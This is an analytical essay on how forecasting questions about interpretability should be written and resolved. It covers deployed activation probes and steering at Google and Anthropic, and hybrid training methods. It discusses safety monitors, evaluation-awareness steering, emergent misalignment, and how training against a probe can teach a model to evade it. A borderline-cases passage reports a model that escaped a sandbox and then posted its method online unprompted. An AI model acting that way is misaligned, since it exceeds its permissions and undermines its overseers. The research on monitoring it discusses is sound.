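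Smaller markets have similar problems. In Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?*, one trader asked whether modules that appear only in a sparse autoencoder's features would count, and whether a part that does date arithmetic would be complex enough. In Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?*, the creator kept discretion over disputed cases and therefore promised not to trade.

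### Full understanding as a finish line

Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* concerns a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The market can't resolve to a percentage, despite its title. It resolves YES once researchers broadly agree that they have solved GPT-2, and stays open until then, with a nominal closing date in 2055. The rules require an understanding of "the majority" of the model's computations in one place and a full understanding in another. One commenter pointed out that the title doesn't match how the market resolves and recommended starting again with a different structure.

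The market's eight traders priced YES at 33%, but this is hard to interpret as a probability because the rules give no way for the market to resolve NO. A trader who was certain that researchers would solve GPT-2 in 23 years, and who could earn 5% a year on mana elsewhere, would also pay 33%, since 1/1.05²³ is about 0.33.

Full understanding is also the stated aim of part of the field. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends this aim against colleagues who have turned to more pragmatic work. In *leogao's Shortform*, the researcher Leo Gao announced a market on whether ambitious interpretability would reach the level of GPT-2 by 2028.

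A reader asked Gao whether the market would resolve YES if a misaligned AI took over the world and then solved interpretability for itself. Gao hadn't thought of that. He said he cared about the market as a sign of whether people believe this is a good research direction. A solution produced largely by AI assistants would count. If an AI killed everyone before 2028, the research would have come too late, and the market would be void or perhaps resolve NO. It would probably also be void if people solved alignment without interpretability and reached full understanding only later.

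That last rule makes the market a weaker guide to the research. If people solved alignment by other means, ambitious interpretability would have turned out to be unnecessary, but Gao would exclude that outcome. A high price would show that traders expect the work to succeed in the remaining cases, but it wouldn't show that the work is necessary.

Another reader objected to using full understanding as the criterion. They doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028, but expected the ideas developed along the way to be useful. For instance, sparse autoencoders rest on assumptions about how models arrange their activations, and researchers could test those assumptions by studying small systems rigorously. Gao replied that a market needs a clear criterion to be resolvable, and encouraged the reader to create a market that captured what they cared about. The reader had no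 interest in prediction markets. They worried that people who doubt full understanding will be achieved often treat that doubt as a reason not to pursue the research, and that Gao seemed to be using his market in the same way.

Gao is right that a market needs a cutoff, but the reader has a good objection to this one. Researchers could understand half of GPT-2 and use what they learned to build better monitors, and the market would still resolve NO. The 2028 forecast about preference optimisation depends even less on full understanding, because a developer can use a probe to block dangerous requests without understanding the rest of the model.

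### Practical use and company conduct

In 2024, Nanda posted a question on Metaculus that came closer to practical use. Forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next year, someone would beat the baselines on a downstream task using sparse autoencoders or a similar method. A downstream task is one that matters outside interpretability research, and the baselines are the simpler methods people would otherwise use. Casper admired the ground rules and thought the 63% forecast was surprisingly low. How Metaculus resolved the question is unconfirmed.

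Research on the same problem shows how hard it can be to reach such a verdict. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, argues that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a model uses, so an improvement over existing baselines would be an alternative form of evidence for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) describes how Nanda's team looked for such an improvement, notably by testing probes on data unlike their training data, and then gave SAE research a lower priority.

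Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, by contrast, reports a success. Goodfire trained probes on sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information and found that they beat other approaches when moved from synthetic to real data. It reports that Rakuten then deployed them. If one success on any task is enough, a vendor's report about its own product could resolve the question to YES, whatever other researchers found on other tasks.

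The closest thing to a market on commercial use is Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via*, which concerns revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. Its 16 traders gave a 64% chance to $10 million or more. The creator will make a best estimate in January 2030 and decide subjectively which work counts. A developer that protects its own chatbot with a probe might earn no identifiable revenue from the probe. The probe might not count anyway, because the creator wants work on understanding a network's computations "in fine detail".

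Other questions concern what AI companies do or declare. In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, the Metaculus user sandman (2025) asks about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Forty-nine forecasters put the chance of such a release at 60%. The question resolves YES if even one frontier model is released without an outside evaluation. If developers release ten frontier models in 2029, and each independently has a 91% chance of being evaluated, the chance that at least one is not evaluated is 61%. The forecast is therefore compatible with outside evaluation being almost universal.

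Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* resolves according to the first official statement before 2030 in which Anthropic gives a confident view of the problem. The market's seven traders gave 11% to the optimistic scenario, in which existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. They gave 56% to the intermediate scenario, in which catastrophe is plausible but avoidable with enough work, and 4% to the pessimistic one, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable. The remaining 29% went to Anthropic making no such statement.

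An employee's remarks count only when the employee is officially speaking for Anthropic. Joint statements with other companies can also count. Anthropic's wording must express more than roughly 80% confidence in one scenario, but it doesn't have to include a number. The market's creator expects some subjectivity in resolving it and won't bet. A personal essay by Amodei would be hard to judge because the rules don't specify when a chief executive is speaking for the company.

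The Anthropic question is easier to resolve because the evidence is public by definition and silence is one of the outcomes, so nobody has to annul the market if the company never makes a statement. The Metaculus question is about conduct, which matters more for safety, but its resolver may have to establish that no outsider tested a particular model. Someone writing a question about probes could use the spokesperson rule to decide which company claims count as evidence, but not to determine whether those claims are true.

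### Defects, and a question nobody seems to have asked

The faults in these markets fall into five groups.

| Defect | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Central term left undefined | Deception tools; submodules; interpretability revenue | Traders bet on how the creator will read the term |
| Title and rules differ | GPT-2; the 200 open problems | Readers take the price as an answer to a different question |
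| Outcomes that distort the price | 50% for OpenAI's weights; no route to NO for GPT-2 | The price isn't the probability of the event |
| Threshold far from the live dispute | Eight of Casper's ten items; complete understanding of GPT-2 | NO is likely on either side's view |
| Weak arrangements for a verdict | Casper's list; OpenAI's weights; Yudkowsky's market | The result depends on a presumption, a missing creator or one person's opinion |

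None of the market resolutions looks wrong, so better resolvers would not have helped much with Casper's list, where the threshold made NO the likely answer before trading began. Writers who want questions that distinguish optimists from sceptics should first ask both for their probabilities and discard any question on which they nearly agree.

Neither Manifold nor Metaculus appears to have a question on whether a developer uses activation probes or steering in a live product, though traders have bet on whether a model from 2019 will be completely understood. Google has put probes against misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Goodfire calls Rakuten's system the first known enterprise use of sparse autoencoders as guardrails for a language model. No resolver has had to decide whether either deployment would count.

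## What counts as production deployment of a probe or steering intervention

People would describe a probe as "in production" if a developer ran it on customers' requests for a year without changing any answers, and also if it blocked requests in only one small product. The cases that developers have disclosed fit on a more precise scale with six steps.

| Step | What the developer does | Evidence | Who could supply it |
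|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | Tests the method on stored data | A paper with its data and results | The researchers, or others who repeat the work |
| Pre-release test | Uses the method to examine a model before release | A system card or an evaluator's report | The developer, or an outside evaluator with access to activations |
| Shadow deployment | Runs it on real traffic and records verdicts that affect nobody | Dates, model, share of traffic, flag rate | The developer, or an auditor who can read its logs |
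| Live logging | Uses the verdicts to find misuse, but answers every request as usual | A statement of what staff do with a flag | The developer or an auditor |
| Live action | Lets a flag change the answer, for instance by blocking it | A description of what a flag triggers, plus users' reports | The developer or an auditor; users can confirm only the blocking |
| Default coverage | Applies live action to ordinary users of a main product unless they obtain an exemption | Named products, share of traffic, exemptions | The developer or an auditor |

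Shadow deployment and live logging may use identical code. In a shadow deployment, the developer uses the probe's outputs to evaluate it, while in live logging the developer uses them to find people who misuse the model. A developer could switch from shadow deployment to live logging by asking someone to act on the probe's flags, so a resolver needs a statement about how staff use them.

From shadow deployment upwards, nearly all the evidence comes from the developer, because activations never leave its servers. A user who sends a hundred borderline requests and gets ten refusals cannot tell what caused them, because the model's training, an external classifier or a probe could each produce the same refusal.

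The top step, default coverage, depends on both what a flag does and how many people the probe covers. A probe that only logs a main product's traffic would not qualify, even if it logged all of it, and neither would one that blocks requests in only 1% of that traffic. A question writer who cares mostly about reach should ask directly what share of traffic the probe covers.

### The Gemini probes

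*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was long prompts, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and an attacker can put one harmful request among a lot of harmless code.

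An attention probe, one of the existing designs, learns which tokens to weigh most. Its score is the average of a value v · y for each token, weighted by the token's importance, exp(q · y), where y is a transformed version of the token's activations and the probe learns q and v. If a harmful token has an importance of e⁵, or about 148, and every other token has an importance of 1, the harmful token carries 13% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.015% in a prompt of a million. In the team's tests, this kind of probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

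The team's first remedy, which they call MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Each head h has its own learned weights and selects the token j with the highest value. The probe adds up these values across heads. Harmless text can't lower a maximum, but a million-token input is more likely than a short one to contain a harmless token that happens to score high.

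For further experiments, the team selected a design that takes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. In the example above, the harmful token carries 94% of the weight in a window of 10, however long the prompt is. The team trained this probe only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but training it cost 22 times as much. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. Both designs they kept from that search used something like MultiMax.

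Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade with two thresholds. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them using written instructions. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The team estimates that the cascade costs about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

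These two figures appear inconsistent. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so if every prompt cost the same to process with Flash, sending it 8% of prompts would cost about one twelfth as much as sending it all of them. Either the figures describe different threshold settings, or the prompts that reached Flash cost, on average, only a quarter as much to process as a typical prompt. The saving on live traffic could also differ, since it depends on how many real requests fall between the thresholds.

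The team writes that the findings informed the use of "misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". They say elsewhere that these probes target cyberattacks, and they thank a group at Google for adding them to production. They don't name the products or give the share of traffic, the starting date or what a flag triggers. They also don't say whether the deployed probe is the one they selected, and findings can "inform" a deployment that uses a different design. Nor do they say whether Flash runs as a second stage after the probe.

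The word "mitigation" suggests that Google acts on the flags, which would make this at least live logging. The team writes in its method description that a developer can respond to a high score with a mitigation instead of letting the model continue, but this describes how such probes work in general. A question about live action in Gemini should stay open on this evidence. Google could settle it by stating what happens to a flagged request.

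### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published much more about its own cascade, but that cascade is harder to place on the scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe trained on the activations of all of Claude's layers at once to recognise exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe keeps scoring the exchange while Claude writes, so it can stop an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

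That makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may share the same harmless opening, but only one may end in harm. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on that opening. To avoid this, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. A position with z = −4 then counts about 3,000 times less than one with z = 4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no added loss. A confident false alarm adds a large loss, which suits a system in which one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

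In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's probe therefore can't trigger a refusal until the classifier has also scored the exchange, whereas in the cascade tested on Gemini, a high enough probe score is enough to flag an exchange.

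The team ran this system on the production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to a single large classifier that reads every exchange. They built that classifier as an intermediate step, and it used 50% more compute than Anthropic's previous system. Relative to the previous system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

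The same paper also reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.036%, but those figures are for a cascade of two external classifiers that the team built before it added probes. The abstract of the version that Cunningham and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives the later system's figures, 40-fold and 0.05%. The difference matters to a resolver reading a summary that leads with the earlier figures, because only the later system would count as a deployment of an internals-based method. Adding the probe cut the cascade's compute by a factor of about eight, but the system with the probe flagged slightly more traffic.

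Cunningham and colleagues call the December trial a shadow deployment, but they also write that the system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5 and define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. A shadow deployment doesn't refuse any queries, so the 0.05% flag rate must be the proportion the system would have refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for a wider audience, calls the same month simply "deployment" and presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, although the paper's figure covers all queries, including any that deserved a refusal. Anthropic also projects that the system would add roughly 1% compute "if applied to" the traffic of a different model, Claude Opus 4.0.

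A resolver would record a shadow deployment based on the paper, but probably live action based on the post. The paper is the better source here because it specifies the kind of deployment. The team calls the system "production-grade", but that describes what the system is fit for and is not evidence that it is in use.

There is no confirmation that this system later began blocking real requests about weapons. Anthropic has stated that all its recent frontier models are accompanied by classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological use, but such classifiers need not contain a probe. The evidence is clearer in cybersecurity, where Anthropic later used similar probes.

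### Anthropic's cyber safeguards in 2026

Anthropic introduced six probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Cyber Security News, they measure activations during a response to detect cyber misuse. Press accounts differ on whether anything was being blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that the probes would flag potential misuse in real time and that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement, "including the ability to block traffic". Axios reported more cautiously, in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), that the new controls "may include" tools that could block traffic, and Cyber Security News also treats blocking as a possibility. These accounts support live logging for Opus 4.6. A question about live action that accepted any credible media report could have resolved differently depending on which article the resolver read.

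Claude Mythos Preview is a much clearer case of live logging. Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes probes that monitor three categories of use: prohibited uses such as developing computer worms, high-risk work such as writing exploits, and often benign activities such as looking for vulnerabilities. The probes flag these uses without blocking any of them, so that trusted defenders can do their work.

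The card lists the probes and restricted access as the two main protections against cyber misuse of Mythos Preview, which was then Anthropic's most capable model for cyberattacks. If "production" required blocking, the probes would not count. That is a good reason to count live logging as production and ask about live action in a separate question. The objection that logging alone doesn't prevent misuse is stronger for a public product, where the developer hasn't vetted the users.

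Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses in models for general release, and it launched Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that did so automatically. SC Media, drawing on coverage in The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rejecting apparently benign material, including exercises for cybersecurity students. The complaints are useful evidence that requests were being blocked in production because they don't come from Anthropic, but they can't show whether a probe was responsible.

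Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as a generally available model with several new classifiers. These screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. When a cyber classifier triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. Some kind of classifier therefore covers the model by default. In a later post, Anthropic listed in detail what the cyber classifiers should block, from ransomware to exploit development, and called them AI systems that accompany the model. Neither that description nor the word "classifier" establishes that they read activations.

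NeuralTrust, an AI security company, gives a more specific account of the next model, Claude Opus 5. It reports that a probe screens internal activations across all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. Cyber Security News adds that requests that trigger the safeguards in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork go automatically to Opus 4.8. Together, the two accounts put this probe at the top of the scale.

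The claim about the probe is probably right, since it matches the design that Anthropic had tested on Sonnet 4.5. But it comes from a vendor that also compares the arrangement to a dedicated AI security layer, and a resolver should find the claim in Anthropic's own words before recording a YES. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that the safeguards match Fable 5's, except that they allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5 therefore probably had a probe too, unless "match" refers only to what the safeguards block. In its September 2026 description of Fable 5.1, Anthropic similarly explains that the safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but not how they detect them.

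A similar architecture at another company wouldn't be enough to show deployment either. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, in which a fast first classifier decides whether content relates to biology. That description fits both a probe and a small external model. A resolver also shouldn't record a NO for OpenAI, Meta or xAI just because a search finds no announcement.

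### Steering

Steering doesn't fit every step of the scale. In a shadow deployment, the developer would have to run a second, steered copy of the model on each request and discard its answers, which would roughly double the compute. Steering has no equivalent of live logging, because a steering vector produces no verdict to record. It counts as live action once a developer applies it to the answers that users receive.

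Anthropic's documented safety uses of steering come from tests before release. In its assessment of Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, Anthropic steered the model against its awareness of being graded and separately inhibited its internal representations of being evaluated. It had done similar work on Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering made that model mention less often that it might be in a test but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. He takes this as a strong argument against such steering in real-world use. A developer who only wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test doesn't need to keep the steering vector in the product.

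In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a model steered to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge. A question about whether a developer will "use steering on live traffic" would have resolved YES because of this demonstration. To exclude such cases, the question should require the developer to state a safety purpose for the steering.

Outsiders would have difficulty discovering live steering unless the developer announced it. Users can see a refusal when a request is blocked, but they can't tell a steered answer from one that different training could have produced. A developer that always adds the same vector could store it in the model's weights as a constant, and the question should specify whether this still counts. It arguably should, because the developer chose the change for its effect on the activations, but a resolver would have to learn the reason for the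 change from the developer.

### Borderline cases

If a developer runs a probe only on its own employees' use of a model, that should not count as production deployment, because most people take "production" to mean products that customers use. Internal use should get its own question, since it also matters for safety. The Mythos Preview card describes a test in which an earlier, internally deployed version escaped from a secured computer, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

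**API only.** Customers who reach a model through an API, the interface that lets other companies build on it, are real users, so a probe that blocks their requests is live action. Whether it is also default coverage depends on which products count as main products, so the writer should name them, including the API if the developer earns much of its revenue there. On Opus 5, Anthropic's own apps automatically pass a flagged request to the older model, while API customers can choose whether to use this feature. The question should therefore ask whether a flag can change or stop the answer, without specifying what replaces it.

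Anthropic lets vetted security professionals apply to have some blocks lifted. A probe with such exemptions can still count as "default coverage" as long as ordinary users have to apply for them. If any user could switch the probe off in the settings, "live action" would be a fairer label.

A probe that runs in only one country, perhaps because a law there requires it, still affects real requests, so it can count as live action. It shouldn't count as default coverage unless the question is about that country. A threshold based on the share of users covered would be more exact, but developers seldom publish the figures a resolver would need.

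Safeguards can change quickly. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had replaced the first version of its safeguard against frontier AI development with one that passes requests to an older model. Under a rule that counts deployment "at any time in 2028", a probe used for two days would qualify. Requiring at least 30 consecutive days of use would exclude brief trials but still count a probe that the developer later retired.

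If a question asks about a single date, such as 31 December, the answer could depend on a brief interruption in availability. Anthropic once announced that it had redeployed Fable 5 and that all users worldwide could now access it, which implies that some previously couldn't. Developers also have to refit a probe for each new model, because activations differ between models. The 30 days should apply to the product, so that a new probe on the next model doesn't restart the count.

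**Third parties.** The guardrail that Goodfire helped Rakuten build should count as Rakuten's deployment, not the underlying model developer's. It would count in a question about any company but not in one about a list of frontier developers. Such cases will mostly involve models with public weights, because customers of a closed model can't read its activations without the developer's help. If a developer sells its model through another company's cloud, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and supplies the probe along with the model, the deployment is the developer's.

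## Classifying methods that mix model internals with training or external classifiers

A developer could train a chatbot on preference comparisons and, in the same run, lower the reward for any answer that activates an internal feature for flattery. Both sides of the dispute could claim this as a success. A question that assigns every method to one side or the other has no right answer here, because the reward combines both signals.

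Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, show how the two combine. Let π₀ be the model before preference training, r the reward, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. The ideal trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The developer can replace r with r − λs, where s is a probe's or feature's score for an unwanted concept and λ is its weight. This multiplies each answer's relative probability by exp(−λs/β). If λ = β, the probability of an answer that scores 2, relative to one that scores 0, falls to about 0.14 times its previous value. The training algorithm is still preference optimisation, but the developer needs the model's internals to compute the reward.

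Other hybrids change activations during training, select training data, or combine a probe with an external classifier. Anthropic has reported running a probe-and-classifier cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The training experiments described below mostly used models with public weights, such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. It is unconfirmed whether any developer has trained a commercial model in these ways.

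### Internals in the reward and the training data

Bhalla and colleagues tested their adjusted reward on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using Dolci, a public preference dataset. Ordinary training on Dolci had made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Adjusting the reward was the only method they compared that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

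*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gave probes a larger role in the reward. The Goodfire team wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. The model must then keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and a further probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is that score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

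Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. The team estimates that using it to score the answers directly would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 13 came from fixing claims after the model made them, and 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. A developer who shipped the trained model without the live probes would keep only the first 10 points. A system card that mentioned "feature rewards" would therefore have to specify whether any probes still run.

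A developer can also use features to choose the data before training starts. Bhalla and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each Dolci pair and looked for groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers. Across the dataset, the shifts they predicted closely matched the changes in the trained model (R² = 0.9), but predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). The search found examples that would teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, to flatter users about their physics theories, and to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

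Finding a problem in the data was easier than removing its effect. Deleting the tokens flagged by a probe or feature worked well for formatting habits such as bold text. But for four behaviours tied to particular prompts, even the best intervention produced a statistically significant reduction in only one, the invented links. To try to stop the model from learning to write questionable fan fiction, the team removed examples with an ordinary search for text patterns. The team had discovered the behaviour through the features, but the filter didn't use them.

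### Changing activations during training

To reduce a trait such as "evil" by steering during fine-tuning, the developer adds that trait's direction, called a persona vector, to the model's activations, then stops adding it when training ends. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to move in that direction. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get the vector by running the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, averaging the activations for each, and subtracting the "helpful" average from the "evil" one.

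They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, steering reduced this by 97% on average across four datasets. In a smaller Qwen model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but training with the vector added at the same strength as before lowered it to 38%. This was one small experiment, but it is a bad sign for a method that would have to work alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback.

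Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, found that steering a model during training left it more accurate on newly taught facts than steering it afterwards. Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 new facts without steering gave 93% accuracy on those facts but also made the model hallucinate more. When they steered strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy was 79% with steering during training and 37% with steering afterwards.

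Steering can also change behaviour that the developer wasn't targeting. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) steered a model towards hallucination during fine-tuning, then tested whether it would comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 72% to 4%, although the model's hallucination score was still 77%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage. In another model, steering for sycophancy raised the attack success rate from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single run.

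The developer can also remove a direction instead of adding it. If v is a direction of length 1, concept ablation fine-tuning replaces h with h − (v · h)v throughout training, so the model must learn the task without that direction. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that the model may need the direction for legitimate purposes. Their alternative, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting weight change, then repeats the fine-tuning while removing that pattern from each update. The model keeps whatever it had already learned along that direction.

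The comparison used a coding model trained to write insecure code. Without protection, the model wrote vulnerable code 93.9% of the time, which was the intended task, and 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The better version of concept ablation reduced misalignment to 0.5% but lowered task performance to 84.8%. GRASP reduced misalignment to zero and task performance to 92.3%. The figures for concept ablation appear to come from its original paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

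The same edit to a model's internals can have different effects during and after training. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports an experiment on a model that had learned a behaviour its training data warned against. Setting four related features to zero while the model answered left the rate of that behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. A question about "feature ablation" should therefore specify when the developer applies it.

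Adversarial training on activations doesn't start from a known concept. An algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change:

minimise over weights [ maximum over small δ of loss(h + δ) ]

A developer could restrict δ to a direction that researchers have already identified, such as one for refusal. Casper noted in 2024 that an attempt to do this hadn't outperformed the unrestricted version, which suggests that knowing what the direction represented gave no advantage.

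### Classifiers that share the monitored model's layers

A developer can also build a classifier by copying the last layers of the monitored model and retraining only the copy. The earlier layers run once, and both the model and the classifier use their output. Cunningham and colleagues found that retraining a single layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier that needed a quarter of the monitored model's compute. By their illustrative figures, the retrained layer needed about 4% of the model's compute. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

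They retrained a copy because training the main model to do this job could have affected its other behaviour and made the safeguard harder to update.

Combining a probe with an external classifier can improve accuracy as well as reduce compute. In some of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a cascade slightly outperformed its second stage alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes. Suppose the external classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the probe sends it 5% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent and no attacker has learned to evade the probe, the cascade wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless prompts and still catches 98% of the harmful prompts the classifier would catch alone.

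### Three tests

Three tests help separate these methods. The access test checks whether a method needs the model's activations at any stage. The removal test checks whether the method's protection would continue if the developer lost access to the activations on the day of release. The understanding test checks whether someone has to know what a particular direction or feature represents.

| Method | Access: needs activations? | Removal: protection continues? | Understanding: needed? |
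|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or feature score as reward | Yes, in training | Yes, apart from any live probes | Only if someone chooses the feature by its meaning |
| Steering during fine-tuning | Yes, in training | Yes | Partly; the vector has to match a named trait |
| Removing a concept's direction | Yes, in training; GRASP uses weights and their updates instead | Yes | Yes for concept ablation; no for GRASP |
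| Adversarial training on activations | Yes, in training | Yes | No |
| Choosing data by internal features | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes, if people decide which features to filter |
| Retrained last layers | Yes, on every request | No | No |
| Probe with an external classifier | Yes, on every request | Only the external classifier's part | No |

A stricter removal test would also take away the activations during training, to see whether a method that uses only text could do the same job. For steering, the obvious substitute is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* support this substitute. One recommends it as simpler than steering because it changes only the prompts. The other reports that one sentence, telling the model that it is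 a malicious, evil assistant, substantially reduced emergent misalignment in several settings.

Kaczér and colleagues compared the prompt directly with steering. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt reduced emergent misalignment by about 42% on average, against 97% for steering, although the prompt was effective in a larger model. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the prompt left accuracy at 91%. Whether internals are necessary therefore depends on the model and the kind of training, so the stricter test is unsuitable for a resolver who has only a system card.

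Researchers disagree most about the understanding test. Casper does not count extra weights trained on an autoencoder's features as interpretability, but Bhalla and colleagues describe steering, feature-based rewards and feature-based filtering as interpretability-based training.

An experiment in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) supports the broader use of the word in at least some cases, because its result depended on what the features represented. Blocking artefact-related features during fine-tuning improved a medical model's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. In Casper's example, by contrast, an algorithm can fit the extra weights without anyone looking at what the features mean.

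The understanding test is too strict for defining internals-based methods, since an ordinary activation probe would fail it. The access test is a better basis for the definition, and the removal test can then check whether the internals still matter after release. A writer who wants to ask about understanding should do so in a separate question.

### Training on a probe's output

Researchers also dispute whether developers should use probes as training signals. A probe is useful as a monitor partly because the model hasn't been trained to change the probe's score. Once the score is part of the reward, training can improve the score by stopping the bad behaviour, or by changing the activations so that the behaviour continues but the probe no longer detects it.

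Prasad and colleagues reply that the developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads what the model in training writes, so changes in that model's activations can't directly raise the reward. The team also rewarded legible, relevant text to make the probe harder to fool with strange wording. After training, the probe chose corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's. The team concludes that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but accepts that this could change with more training. The evidence so far covers one model and one behaviour, and it comes from the method's own developers.

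Their other reply is that training can exploit any learned reward, including one based on human preferences, and that a simple probe leaves less room for this than a large reward model. The comparison is fair for training signals, but it doesn't address the worry about monitoring. If training exploits a reward model, the developer may still have working probes for monitoring. The remedy is to keep some probes out of training, as Prasad and colleagues did with the probes that detect false claims, although a change that defeats one probe could also weaken another that reads similar information.

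Two experiments with other hybrids give some reason to worry that training can get around a constraint on one direction, though neither used a probe as the reward. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a version of their method that blocked a direction found from labelled examples. After one pass through the training data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but after two passes 3.3% were, close to the 4.0% without protection. They think the model had encoded the same persona along new directions. GRASP itself showed no such relapse after three passes. Bhalla and colleagues found that steering to strengthen refusals during training made the refusal direction less effective for steering the finished model.

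If a developer trains a model against the same probe it uses for monitoring, the probe's accuracy before training is poor evidence of its accuracy afterwards. Anyone writing a question about monitoring should therefore ask whether the developer did this.

### A rule for counting hybrids

For forecasting questions, the following definitions are precise enough to apply to a developer's description of its methods:

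- A method is **internals-based** if it reads or changes activations or weights directly and doesn't depend on preference training, other fine-tuning or an external classifier.
- A method is **preference-based** if it trains the model on judgements of its outputs and no step reads or changes particular activations or weights.
- A method is **hybrid** if it combines a step that uses internals with preference training, other fine-tuning or an external classifier.

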